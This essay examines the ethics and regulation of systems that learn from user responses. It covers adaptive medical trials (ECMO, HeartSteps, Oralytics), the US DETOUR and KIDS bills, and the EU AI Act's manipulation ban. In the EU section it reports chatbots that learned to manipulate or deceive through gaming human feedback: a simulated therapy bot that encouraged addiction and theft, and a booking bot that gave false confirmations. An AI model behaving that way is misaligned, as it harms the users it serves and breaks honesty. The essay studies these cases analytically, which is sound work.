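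The missing hypothesis may be the hardest gap for a board to fill, because boards weigh the risk to participants against the value of the knowledge, and an RL system isn't designed to answer any question of general interest. Suppose Facebook had rewarded a system for the number of words people post. From the 2012 figures, it would have learned to keep positive posts in the feed, since people wrote 3.3% fewer words when those were hidden, and to give much less weight to keeping negative ones. Users might well have liked the result. But if angry posts had made people write more, the system would have learned to show those just as readily. In either case, nobody at Facebook would have set out to study moods, no journal editor would have had a paper to worry about, and Maryland's law probably wouldn't have applied.

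This also weakens the best argument for experiments. In Meyer's examples, a test replaces somebody's hunch with a finding that others can check and use. A learning system's results stay in its parameters, where they improve the reward but may not teach anyone anything. Her point about untested policies still holds, because a feed that never explores is also an untested policy.

A board could make up for part of the difference. It could approve a system for six months at a time, so that the company had to come back with results. It could also require surveys of things the reward leaves out, such as mood or sleep, and set a level at which exploration must stop. A company that keeps the records it needs for training on a log could also tell a user afterwards which posts in her feed were there as an experiment.

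## Health trials in which the treatment adapts to the patient's response

Review boards have approved experiments that adapt to people's responses since at least the early 1980s. In one, doctors at the University of Michigan tested a modified heart-lung machine on newborn babies whose lungs were failing, and each baby's survival or death changed the next baby's odds of receiving the treatment. More recent trials use reinforcement learning in phone apps to find out when a reminder to walk or brush one's teeth helps.

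### A trial with one control patient

The machine, called ECMO, pumps blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it, so that the lungs can rest. By the time of the trial, doctors at three centres had used it on 55 dying babies, and more than half had survived. In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) explain that they felt obliged to run a randomised trial but were reluctant to withhold a possibly lifesaving treatment from half the patients. They chose "randomised play-the-winner", a method from 1969 that, they say, nobody had yet used in a clinical study.

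The trial enrolled babies over two kilograms whose chance of dying was 80% or more. Statisticians chose each baby's treatment by drawing a ball from an imaginary urn and then putting it back. The urn started with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. Once they knew the outcome, they added an ECMO ball if the baby had survived on ECMO or died on conventional treatment, and a conventional ball otherwise. When they had added ten balls of one kind, they would stop drawing and use that treatment. In reinforcement learning terms, survival was the reward and the urn was the policy.

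The first baby got ECMO and survived. The second had a one-in-three chance of conventional treatment, got it, and died. That made the odds three to one in favour of ECMO, and every later baby got ECMO and survived. The stopping rule took effect after ten babies, and two more then received ECMO without random assignment. In total, all eleven babies who received ECMO survived, and the one who received conventional treatment died.

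The design made such a lopsided result likely. If every ECMO baby survives and every other baby dies, baby number $k$ has a chance of $1/(k+1)$ of getting conventional treatment, so the expected number of control patients among the first ten is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{1}{k+1}\approx 2.0.$$

There was a 9% chance of having none. Bartlett and colleagues wrote that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. Even with three pairs, the expected number would have been only 3.1.

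One death is weak evidence about conventional treatment, since a single control patient would die half the time even if the treatment saved half of such babies. Bartlett and colleagues therefore relied on evidence from outside the trial. More than 90% of babies this ill had died in their unit before it used ECMO, and eight more babies who received ECMO after the trial all survived, making 19 survivors in a row. Since $0.785^{19}\approx0.01$, a treatment that saves 78.5% of patients would produce such a run about 1% of the time, so ECMO looks better as long as conventional treatment saves clearly fewer than that. This reasoning is sound if the old death rate still applied, but a randomised trial is meant to avoid relying on past patients.

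Critics were not satisfied, and a team in Boston ran a second trial, published in 1989. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* reports that 28 of 29 babies survived on ECMO and six of ten on conventional treatment. Conventional treatment did far better there than Michigan's records would have predicted, though the babies may not have been equally ill. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) still calls the value of ECMO for newborns controversial. A later review of four trials found survival rates of 77% with ECMO and 44% without. The Michigan doctors were right about ECMO, and their method spared babies in their own trial, but it left doubts that later trials had to settle with their own control groups.

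The urn also reflected only outcomes that doctors could see within days. Three of the eleven survivors later died, two from conditions they were born with and one, at 18 months, after a brain haemorrhage during treatment. A rule that adapts quickly needs a quick outcome, so neither the urn nor a system trained on thumbs-up ratings can take account of harm that appears a year later.

The consent procedure was also unusual. The researchers made the draw first and asked for consent only if it assigned the baby to ECMO. All the parents they asked agreed. Bartlett and colleagues argued that only the new treatment required consent, and that asking distraught parents before the draw would confuse them and leave them feeling guilty if the baby died. This was considerate, but it meant that the control baby's parents never agreed to let a draw decide whether their child would be offered ECMO. The university's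 review board approved the study. According to *Pediatric ECMO Research*, the Michigan and Boston trials both led to controversy about consent and randomisation.

### Walking suggestions in HeartSteps

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk more. Susan Murphy, a statistician at Harvard, and her colleagues have deployed it four times, starting with a version that didn't learn. In that first trial, inactive but healthy adults wore a step counter for 42 days. Five times a day, the app randomly determined whether to send a suggestion suited to the moment. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports 37 participants and a sending probability of 0.30, while *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (2019) reports 44 and 0.6. The probabilities may differ because there were two kinds of suggestion, to walk or to break up a long period of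 sitting.

The trial did not randomize every decision. The app sent nothing to people who were driving, and *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) adds that it also sent nothing to anyone who was already walking or had stopped walking within the last 90 seconds.

The outcome was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that by day 29 the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the walking suggestions. This is useful evidence for those who doubt that software can easily change people, since the app's only purpose was to get its users to walk more and they had volunteered. But a notification is a weak influence compared with a feed that someone reads for two hours a day.

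The second version did learn, using a contextual bandit, a simple form of RL that chooses one action for the current situation without planning a sequence. It ran for 90 days with people whose blood pressure was slightly raised, and its starting estimates came from the first trial's data. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) warns that such a system can't explore arbitrarily, because people who get too many messages feel burdened, stop noticing them and disengage. The survey says the reward may be based on later step counts, how people feel about exercise, or their engagement with the app. Engagement with the app is uncomfortably close to what a feed measures.

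All four trials were small. To build realistic simulated participants, *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) uses data from a separate group of about 1,500 people with activity trackers, more than ten times the number in any one HeartSteps trial.

### Brushing prompts in Oralytics

The best-documented of these learning systems is Oralytics, which Murphy's group built with dentists and behavioural scientists. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Each patient got an electric toothbrush with sensors and used the app for 70 days. An hour before the usual morning and evening brushing times, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt, for a total of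 140 decisions per patient. The prompts included feedback on earlier brushing, dental information, and the chance to win a gift for oneself or a charity, according to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022).

In outline, the reward after each decision was

$$R_t=Q_t-C_t.$$

$Q_t$ measures the brushing that followed, in seconds, and $C_t$ is a penalty for the estimated effect of a prompt on later brushing, since people tire of prompts. The penalty lets a bandit account for some future effects without a long horizon. Netflix and Pinterest use forecasts in a similar way, but to reward whatever brings people back rather than to discourage unnecessary messages. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022), the researchers trained the algorithm on the penalised reward but judged it by brushing alone.

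The algorithm estimates how many seconds a prompt adds in a given situation as $f(s)^\top\beta$. The vector $f(s)$ contains a constant, the time of day, the person's recent brushing, how many prompts she has had lately and whether she opened the app the day before. The weights $\beta$ set how much each of these counts in the estimate. The algorithm stores a range of plausible weights and updates it every Sunday with the data from all participants.

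The algorithm then chooses by a version of Thompson sampling, in which the chance of taking an action equals the estimated probability that the action is best. Suppose it estimates that a prompt will add five seconds, with a standard deviation of ten. The probability that the true effect is positive is about 69%, so it sends the prompt 69% of the time. If more data cut the standard deviation to three, that probability would rise to 95%. The algorithm therefore explores less as evidence accumulates, without a preset schedule.

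Oralytics changes this method in one respect. Its probability of sending a prompt is

$$\pi=\mathbb{E}_\beta\left[\rho\left(f(s)^\top\beta\right)\right],$$

where ordinary Thompson sampling would use a function $\rho$ that jumps from 0 to 1 as the effect becomes positive. Oralytics uses a smooth S-shaped curve instead. With a jump, a prompt that makes almost no difference could end up with nearly any probability, depending on luck in the early data, and a repeat of the trial might produce a quite different policy. Designers can also set the ends of such a curve. If it ran from 0.2 to 0.8, for instance, no participant would be certain to get a prompt or certain to get none. When researchers later estimated what a policy of sending half the time would have achieved, no decision would count more than $0.5/0.2=2.5$ times, compared with fifty times in the earlier example of a rarely shown post.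 The limit has a cost, because someone whom prompts never help would still get about 28 of them in 70 days.

To test whether the algorithm had learned anything, Trella and colleagues analysed data from 72 participants, leaving out seven whose data had been spoiled by an engineering fault. For each of 16 situations, they re-ran the algorithm 500 times in a simulation in which prompts had no effect in that situation, to see what apparent learning chance alone would produce. The algorithm had learned that a prompt helps in the evening for people who had recently brushed for only about 28 seconds, received few prompts and not opened the app. It had also learned that prompts are useless in the morning for people who already brush well, use the app and get plenty of prompts. In another situation, poor brushers in the morning, its estimates had climbed steadily in favour of prompting, but the simulation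 produced much the same pattern by chance, so a company that looked only at the rising estimates could easily have mistaken them for a success.

In simulations built from the trial's data, personalisation did not increase brushing time. One shared policy produced an average of 69.7 seconds of brushing, and separate policies for each person produced 69.4. An algorithm can learn little about an individual from 140 noisy decisions, though a platform with years of clicks has much more data on each person.

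These results concern only the algorithm. Trella and colleagues left the main dental health outcomes to a separate analysis. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) describes a one-arm trial in which everyone received the app, so the trial can't show whether the app is better than no app. The researchers planned to begin the next phase, a randomised controlled trial, in spring 2025.

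### What the researchers fixed in advance

The review board of the University of California, Los Angeles, approved the protocol and consent procedures for Oralytics before the trial began. A consent form for such a trial can explain to patients, without any mathematics, that software will decide twice a day whether to send a prompt, that it will use data from the toothbrush and the app, and that its rule will change every week based on all participants' brushing.

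Oralytics can change its policy every Sunday without changing the approved study, because its researchers fixed the learning rule, the two possible actions and the reward in the protocol. The funder's rules were another reason to fix them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires researchers to register the trials it pays for, and Trella and colleagues take this to include the algorithm. They see improvised changes during a trial as a threat to its value, because other scientists could no longer tell what treatment the participants had received.

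The team also specified in advance what the software would do when something failed. Every morning it drew up a schedule for all of a participant's remaining days in the trial, and if the connection failed, the phone followed the last schedule it had. If the software couldn't build a schedule properly, it chose each action with probability 0.5. If data arrived damaged, it stored them but didn't learn from them. An automatic monitoring system triggered these measures, and the trial needed all three. In November 2023 the learning service went down for two days, affecting 23 participants, and another outage in January affected 24. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that the team had already tried a pilot version on ten people in spring 2023.

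This kind of monitoring detects software that malfunctions, but it would miss harm from software that works as designed, which is the main worry about feeds and chatbots. Oralytics didn't need a complicated stopping rule because an unwanted prompt about brushing does little harm and each person's participation ended after 70 days. The ECMO trial needed a stopping rule based on deaths and survivals, and its researchers wrote one before the first baby entered.

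### Guidance on adaptive trials

Drug regulators have guidance for trials that change as results come in. ACRP's *FDA Offers Guidance on Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2019) reports the final version of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance for drugs and biological products. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, has since drafted its own guideline. The FDA published it for comment as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), marked as non-binding and not for implementation. In *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, the Swiss regulator Swissmedic names only a different guideline as adopted in final form, so E20 was apparently still a draft in the summer of 2026.

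In the FDA draft, an adaptive design allows only changes that the researchers planned before the trial began. They must describe the rule for each change, justify it, and keep the number of changes small. An independent committee should see the unblinded results and recommend changes. The company that pays for the trial normally doesn't see those results. A separate group of statisticians, preferably from outside the company, prepares the figures for the committee.

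The draft acknowledges that shifting the odds towards the treatment that is doing better, as the Michigan urn did, may mean fewer patients get the worse one. But it warns that this method can find effects that don't exist if patients or their care change over time. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and general care improves so that recovery rises from 50% in the first hundred patients to 70% in the second hundred. If the first hundred are split evenly and 80 of the second hundred get treatment A, then A's overall recovery rate is 62% and B's is 56%. The gap comes entirely from when patients were treated, and comparing the treatments within each period removes it. A feed that learns during an election or over Christmas can make the same mistake, and perhaps nobody will ever check for it.

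The guidance fits Oralytics only in part. In the ECMO trial, the changing odds were part of the experiment, and the urn was no longer needed once the doctors had their answer. Trella and colleagues point out that in Oralytics the learning algorithm is itself part of the treatment. It could go on learning if dentists adopted the app, and a commercial feed is more like Oralytics in this respect. Rules for testing a drug reliably don't cover how long a product may keep learning from its users.

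### What a platform could copy

A company could file its learning rule and reward with a board in advance, as the Oralytics researchers did, prepare fallbacks and have outsiders monitor the results. It could do this with any number of users. These steps would slow down a company that changes its reward every month, but they are technically feasible. People would learn much less from a list of the permitted actions, though, because a feed can show any of several million videos.

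Explaining a trial personally to each participant before asking for consent takes much more time at scale. At ten minutes each, it would take about 13 hours for Oralytics's 79 participants and some 167,000 hours for a million users, or roughly ninety years of one person's working time. A screen with an "I agree" button takes almost no staff time, but it has the same problem as Facebook's data policy. A company could instead learn only from users who volunteer. Meta recruited more than 23,000 consenting Facebook users for one of its 2020 election experiments, enough for a good deal of training and testing. Volunteers may differ from other users, though, so a policy trained on them might suit the others less well.

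The reward is the greatest difference. HeartSteps and Oralytics both try to change people's habits, and their rewards rise when they succeed, so a test based on incentive alone would class them with manipulative feeds, and a ban based on the training method alone might cover them too. They can be defended because participants know which habit the software is trying to change and have signed up to change it. Rewarding viewing time can't be defended this way unless users want to watch more. Even in health research the reward deserves scrutiny, since seconds of brushing are only a rough measure of healthy teeth, and a company selling a health app might prefer to reward how often people open it. A review board can question the choice of reward before anyone enrols.

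Refusing is also easier in a trial. A dental patient who turns down Oralytics or leaves halfway can still see her dentist, because the app only supplements ordinary care. Someone who objects to a learning feed usually has to leave the platform and give up the friends and customers she reaches there. A company could instead offer her the same service with a fixed policy that doesn't experiment on her or train on her reactions. That policy would still reflect what the system had learned from other people, so a badly chosen reward could still affect her.

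## The DETOUR Act: consent and review boards for large platforms

The Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act, or DETOUR Act, is a US bill that would have required the largest platforms to get users' consent and a review board's approval before running behavioural experiments on users. In 2014 its lead sponsor, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to investigate Facebook's mood experiment, according to the Augusta Free Press article *Senators introduce bill to ban manipulative dark patterns*. He and Senator Deb Fischer of Nebraska introduced the bill in April 2019 and new versions in December 2021 and July 2023.

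Most of the bill's publicity concerned dark patterns, which are interfaces that trick people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, for example by hiding the "no" button. The bill would ban large platforms from using dark patterns to obtain consent or personal data, and from using designs that cultivate compulsive use by children. It would also ban them from dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each user's consent.

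### Who and what the bill covers

All three versions apply to companies under the FTC's jurisdiction whose online service has more than 100 million "authenticated users" in any 30-day period. None defines the term. According to American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC*, a critical analysis of the first version, the bill would have covered Facebook, Instagram and Facebook Messenger if only Americans with accounts counted. It would also have covered YouTube, Reddit and Gmail if accounts anywhere in the world counted, and the *New York Times* if any visitor counted. No definition of the term would cover the Zurich researchers, because a university that posts on somebody else's forum doesn't operate it.

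The definition of research changed more than anything else. The U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2019) covers the study of "overt or observable actions and mental phenomena inferred from behavior". The 2021 version changes "and" to "or". Neither definition depends on whether the study is meant to produce general knowledge, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by calling its experiment a product test, though it could under the Common Rule or Maryland's law.

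The U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2023) is much narrower. It applies only to "covered research", which must involve interventions "designed by the experimenter or researcher to alter or manipulate the emotions of users". The Facebook experiment of 2012 fits that description almost exactly, but very little of what platforms do every day does.

### Consent, disclosure and the board

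The duties changed less between versions:

| | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Voluntary agreement, after information about benefits, risks and consequences | The same, but express and affirmative | An affirmative act, after a clear description of the specific practice |
| Who cannot consent | Under-13s | Under-13s | Under-17s |
| What the company tells each user, at least every 90 days | Experiments on her that were meant to raise engagement or sales | The general purpose of any experiment that used her data | The general purpose of any covered research that used her data |
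| What it tells the public, at least every 90 days | Experiments meant to raise engagement or sales | The same | Covered research meant to raise engagement or sales |
| If consent was faulty | No special rule | Get proper consent within two business days or delete the data | The same |
| Opting out later | No special rule | No special rule | The company must provide a way |

In every version, agreeing to general terms of service doesn't count as consent. A parent can't consent for a child, so companies would have to leave children out of these experiments. The bill also has nothing like the Common Rule's consent waiver for minimal-risk research, so even if a board approved a harmless test, the company would still need consent from everyone in it.

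The deletion rule would work badly for a learning system. Deleting a user's clicks doesn't undo what the policy has learned from them, and the bill doesn't mention models trained on the data. The 2023 version also exempts aggregated data from deletion, and a company could argue that a network's parameters are aggregated data.

The company would designate its own review board, which must have the power to approve, change or reject research. The board would register with the FTC and disclose its members' names, résumés, pay and conflicts of interest. It would also describe its place in the company and its procedure for vetoing a study. The FTC would have one year from enactment in the first two versions of the bill, and two years in the third, to write rules protecting the board from improper influence.

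The FTC would also enforce the act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a breach would count as a violation of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, so the agency could sue for redress without first going through its burdensome rulemaking procedure. The bill doesn't give users or state attorneys general a right to sue.

In the first two versions, large platforms could form a standards body with at least one director who represented users and took no money from the industry. The FTC could not sue a company that had relied in good faith on this body's guidance. The 2023 version drops the standards body. It protects only companies that rely on the FTC's own definitions of harmless design, which the agency would base on work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

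### A button, a feed and a chatbot

Suppose a company shows half its users a green button and half a blue one, and counts the clicks. It has divided users into groups to study observable actions, so the 2021 version requires consent from all of them. Under the 2019 version, a lawyer could argue that the test doesn't need consent, because "and" means a study must also examine mental phenomena, and counting clicks doesn't. This argument is weak, since a company that concludes people prefer green has inferred something mental from their behaviour. The 2023 version doesn't cover the test, because the company didn't choose the colours to change anyone's emotions.

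The 2019 bill didn't exempt such tests from the consent rule, although American Action Forum believed it did. The bill mentions trivial ("de minimis") interface changes that result from testing styles, layouts or text, but it lists them as conduct that doesn't impair users' autonomy or cultivate compulsive use, so the exemption applies only to the other two prohibitions. The standards body might have protected companies better, because a company that relied in good faith on guidance treating colour tests as harmless would have been safe from the FTC.

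How the first two versions apply to a feed that learns continuously from clicks depends on the words "study" and "groups". The feed tries out posts and records observable actions to learn their effect, which sounds like an experiment. The company could reply that software adjusting itself is part of the product's normal operation and nobody is studying anything. Even if a court rejected this argument, the consent rule would apply only if the company sorted users into groups. Exploration randomises single decisions, so a user may get an exploratory post and an ordinary one a minute later without belonging to a group. The duties of disclosure and board review don't depend on groups, so the feed would most likely need a board's approval but not its users' consent. If the company compares the feed with its predecessor on separate sets of users, as engineers at YouTube and Facebook did with their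 learning systems, it creates groups and needs consent as well.

Because its definition depends on intent, the 2023 version applies none of these duties to the same feed, even if the feed learns to make people angry without any experimenter designing it to do so. Critics of these systems fear this kind of harm most.

When a chatbot is retrained every week on its users' ratings, the company is inferring satisfaction from observable actions. This is easier to call a study than the feed is, because staff collect a set of data and evaluate a new model before each release. If it counts as a study, both early versions of the bill would probably require board approval and disclosure. If everyone gets the same model each week, users aren't divided into groups. But OpenAI, for example, first tried its April 2025 update on a small share of users, and that split would have required consent.

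The 2023 version would exempt this chatbot too, unless its makers set out to change people's feelings. Meta's experiment with hearts is a borderline case, because the engineers could say they were measuring approval rather than trying to produce affection. Oddly, under this wording a large companion app would need consent to test which replies comfort lonely people, but might not need it to test which replies keep them talking.

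### Objections and answers

American Action Forum objected mainly to the power the bill would give the FTC. The ban on dark patterns covers any interface with the "substantial effect" of impairing user autonomy to obtain data. On the broadest reading, that would make nearly every large site presumptively illegal. The sponsors later defined user autonomy as the technical ability to use an interface as one intends, which removes some of the vagueness. Davis Wright Tremaine saw nearly the opposite risk, that the FTC might be reluctant to use behavioural economics to judge whether a practice was unfair, which it had not generally done before.

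The effect on routine testing is a stronger objection to the first two versions. American Action Forum cites 7,000 A/B tests at Google in 2011. If all five members of a board spent an hour on each test, the reviews would take 35,000 hours, or a year's work for about nineteen full-time staff. Google could afford that, but consent would be harder to organise. If each test involved a random 1% of users, the average user would be in 70 tests a year and would get more than one consent request a week.

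The 2019 disclosures cover only experiments meant to promote engagement or sales, so companies would not have to report every small change to their spam filters, which the think tank also feared would help spammers get round them. The consent rule does help spammers, because a company must get a spammer's agreement before testing a new filter on him, and he will refuse.

Consent fatigue is a related worry. AdExchanger's *A New Bill Could Make It Illegal For Online Platforms To Exploit* describes companies that want to be open but fear tiring people with notices, though vague notices are no better. Someone who clicks "yes" 70 times a year has probably stopped reading. A single request covering all future tests would be less annoying, but it would tell people little about each test, and the 2023 version of the bill requires consent to a "specific act or practice".

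Consent fatigue may be less of a problem for continuous learning than for A/B testing. A company could explain once, on a separate screen, that its feed tries posts out on people and learns from their clicks, because the practice stays the same even though the posts change. The consent form for a trial like Oralytics works much the same way. A company that asks honestly would also have some protection from rivals that don't, since the bill forbids interfaces that impair people's choice in order to obtain their consent. The 2023 version removes most of the fatigue by leaving out most experiments, which is a lot to give up for fewer notices.

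The last objection is that the board may not be independent of the company. Senator Mark Warner's office (2023) called it an "internal Independent Review Board". The bill requires members to declare conflicts of interest but doesn't stop those with conflicts from voting. It requires no outside member, sets no minimum size and doesn't make the board publish its decisions. The early versions don't state what a board should weigh when it approves a study.

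Universities also set up the boards that review their own researchers, so being appointed by the institution isn't enough to disqualify a board. The FTC could have written the Common Rule's safeguards on both points into its rules for platforms. Even a weak board under this bill would have had more power than the Zurich ethics committee, which could only advise. But how well the boards worked would have depended on FTC rules, and the bill left the content of those rules almost entirely open.

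Supporters compared the bill with platforms' existing practice of experimenting without telling anyone. One supporter, quoted in Augusta Free Press' *DETOUR Act seeks to provide more transparency for social media users*, condemned "secret psychological experiments conducted by corporations". Senator John Thune, a Republican cosponsor of the later versions, particularly praised the requirement to tell users about research meant to promote engagement, according to Augusta Free Press' *Warner, Fischer tout support for protecting consumers against dark patterns online*. The objections to the bill are weakest against disclosure. A notice every 90 days takes little effort, doesn't invalidate the experiment, and would give researchers and journalists a list of what companies had tried.

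### What became of it

The bill never became law. The 2021 version had a nearly identical House companion, the *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021). The 2023 version went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Warner introduced it, and BillTrack50 records no further action before it expired with that Congress on 3 January 2025. Nobody appears to have reintroduced it since. In June 2026 Warner published a draft bill on a different subject, the AI AGENT Act, which would require AI assistants to act in their users' interests when shopping or choosing content for them (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*).

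A bill about children includes part of the idea. The House passed the KIDS Act on 29 June 2026 by 267 votes to 117 and sent it to the Senate, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Its Stop Profiling Youth and Kids Act would bar platforms from market or product-focused research on users they know to be under 17. A draft that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) prepared a week before the vote makes exceptions for research that a law requires and research used "solely" to improve privacy, security, transparency or safety. A platform could therefore test whether a reminder to stop scrolling protects teenagers, but it couldn't use the results to keep them watching. The U.S. Senate's separate *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025) also has a section on market research.

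The House bill replaces DETOUR's consent and review with a plain ban. According to PolicySoup's *SPY Kids Act*, the original proposal allowed research on 13- to 16-year-olds if a parent agreed, but the June draft doesn't. Enforcement is stronger than under DETOUR because both the FTC and state attorneys general could sue. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) notes that the research ban applies only if a company actually knows a user's age or wilfully disregards it. A court would probably want evidence that the company thought the user was very likely a minor and deliberately avoided finding out, so a platform that never asks users their age might not violate the ban.

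The ban also applies only to platforms whose main purpose is sharing users' own content, which leaves out most chatbots. Testing different buttons on users known to be teenagers would almost certainly count as product research. A feed that learns from users' reactions is a less clear case, because the draft permits companies to process personal information "solely for measuring or reporting" how content performs. Counting clicks fits that description, but using the counts to decide what a fifteen-year-old sees next goes beyond it. The ban would not protect users aged 17 and over.

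## The EU AI Act: a ban on manipulation and rules for real-world testing

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, protects users of every age, whether or not a company has run an experiment on them. Article 5 bans AI systems that manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions. Articles 60 and 61 let developers test certain "high-risk" systems on consenting people before the systems go on sale. None of these articles restricts the training method, so a company may reward a system for clicks or ratings as long as the system doesn't break the ban.

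### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits a practice only if it meets four conditions at once:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The technique materially distorts a person's behaviour, or aims to. It must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she takes one she would not otherwise have taken.
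4. That decision causes significant harm to her or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain these conditions with dozens of examples. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, for example through images shown too briefly to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice in a scam. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or personal weaknesses, and the ban can apply even if a person knows about the attempt to influence her but can't resist it. The ban therefore doesn't always require covertness, which is one of the usual philosophical tests of manipulation.

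A technique materially distorts behaviour if it substantially reduces someone's ability to make an informed choice, including when they form opinions and beliefs. As in EU consumer law, authorities normally ask how an average member of the affected group would react. If a system tailors its manipulation to each person, authorities may instead consider how it affects particular individuals. This exception matters for a chatbot that manipulates only 2% of its users, because the average user would notice nothing wrong.

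The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Act doesn't define "significant", but the Commission suggests considering how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Two of its examples are companion apps with human-like personalities. One makes users emotionally dependent and may lead some to suicidal behaviour, so the ban could apply. The other also uses its personality to increase engagement but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment, so it falls outside the ban. Both developers might have used the same reward, and neither might know at launch whether its app would cause such harm.

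Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. The authority must still show distorted behaviour and significant harm. It does not have to show that people's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, since they may have less of that ability to begin with. The Commission gives the example of a game that analyses each child's behaviour and gives unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. A game that learned when to give rewards by using minutes played as its training signal could easily end up doing this.

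Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can be lonely. Lonely adults who use companion apps would have to rely on the harder test in Article 5(1)(a).

Persuasion remains legal if it is open and respects people's choices. The Commission would even allow a language-learning app to use subliminal techniques if users knew about them and could freely decide whether to use the app. The ban is therefore unlikely to affect HeartSteps and Oralytics.

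### A tactic that nobody designed

The Commission argues that the ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, although the word "purposefully" suggests otherwise. In its reading, the article covers techniques with the "effect" of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective, and a system can adopt a manipulative technique by itself. Citing the review of manipulation by Carroll and colleagues, the Commission says a system may learn such techniques from its training data, or because manipulation is a way to "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. It treats deception similarly, since a system may learn to deceive because doing so improves its performance.

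This reading covers the main worry about rewarding machines for how people respond, but the Commission would not apply the ban if the manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate precautions. The Commission also says that authorities should interpret all the prohibitions in Article 5 narrowly, because they carry the Act's highest fines. A company's lawyer could use that advice to argue that "purposefully" requires a human purpose.

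Suppose a company had released the therapy chatbot from Williams and colleagues' simulations, which encouraged a small minority of users in their addictions. The behaviour was hardly incidental, because the chatbot had learned it from those users' ratings. A user who followed its advice to steal medication and gamble with the proceeds would have suffered significant harm. The company could not easily call this harm unforeseeable, since the researchers published their results in 2024.

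The company's best defence would be to show that it had filtered its training data, added safety training and run the standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. None of these precautions was reliable in the experiments, but the Commission lists industry standards and state-of-the-art practices among the measures that help a provider avoid the ban. If an authority accepted the precautions as appropriate, the chatbot might be legal until someone discovered what it was doing. After that the defence would be much weaker, because a provider has to keep its system within the law for as long as people use it.

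Because of the harm condition, the ban wouldn't cover the booking chatbot from the same study. Its false confirmations were plainly deceptive, but a missed restaurant table isn't significant harm. The ban would apply only if the stakes were much higher, for instance if the chatbot arranged urgent medical appointments.

Feeds are harder to fit into the article. The gradual change that Russell describes is spread over thousands of posts, so perhaps no single decision stands out as one the user would not otherwise have taken. The Commission's definition of harm covers some extreme cases, such as a chatbot that exploits migrants' discontent and pushes them towards violence. But shifts in political feeling as small as those in the experiments on X would almost certainly not count.

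### Proving an effect

An authority doesn't have to wait until someone is hurt. It needs enough evidence that the technique is capable of distorting behaviour and that significant harm is reasonably likely to follow. For a system that learned its tactic from users' reactions, the evidence might look like this:

| What the authority has to show | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
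| A manipulative or deceptive technique | The reward formula; replies to the same prompts before and after training | The prompts must contain the cue that triggers the behaviour |
| Distorted behaviour | A comparison of users randomly given different versions | Company logs may not record what users did afterwards |
| Likely significant harm | Complaints, surveys, medical or financial records | People already in distress may be more likely to use the product |
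| Harm that the provider could have foreseen | Internal tests, staff warnings, published research | Good results on standard tests look like proper care |

The most convincing evidence of distorted behaviour would be a randomised comparison. Its size depends heavily on whether the authority knows whom to look at. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of people would lose a serious sum by gambling in a given month anyway, and that the chatbot raises this to 10% among the 2% of users it exploits. Across all users, the rate rises only from 5% to 5.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each of the two groups needs about

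$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people. That is about 750,000 per group if the authority compares all users, but only 430 if it can identify the exploitable ones and compare them alone. A large company has enough users for either comparison. However, nobody is likely to collect gambling losses from 1.5 million people, whereas a survey of 860 is an ordinary piece of research. The authority therefore needs the conversation logs, to find out which users the system treats differently.

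The authority also needs a comparison group. If the company ran an A/B test before the release, its records show who received which version. A company that skips the test and gives everyone the new version on the same day leaves less evidence against itself, because the authority can only compare users before and after the release, and many other things may have changed in the meantime.

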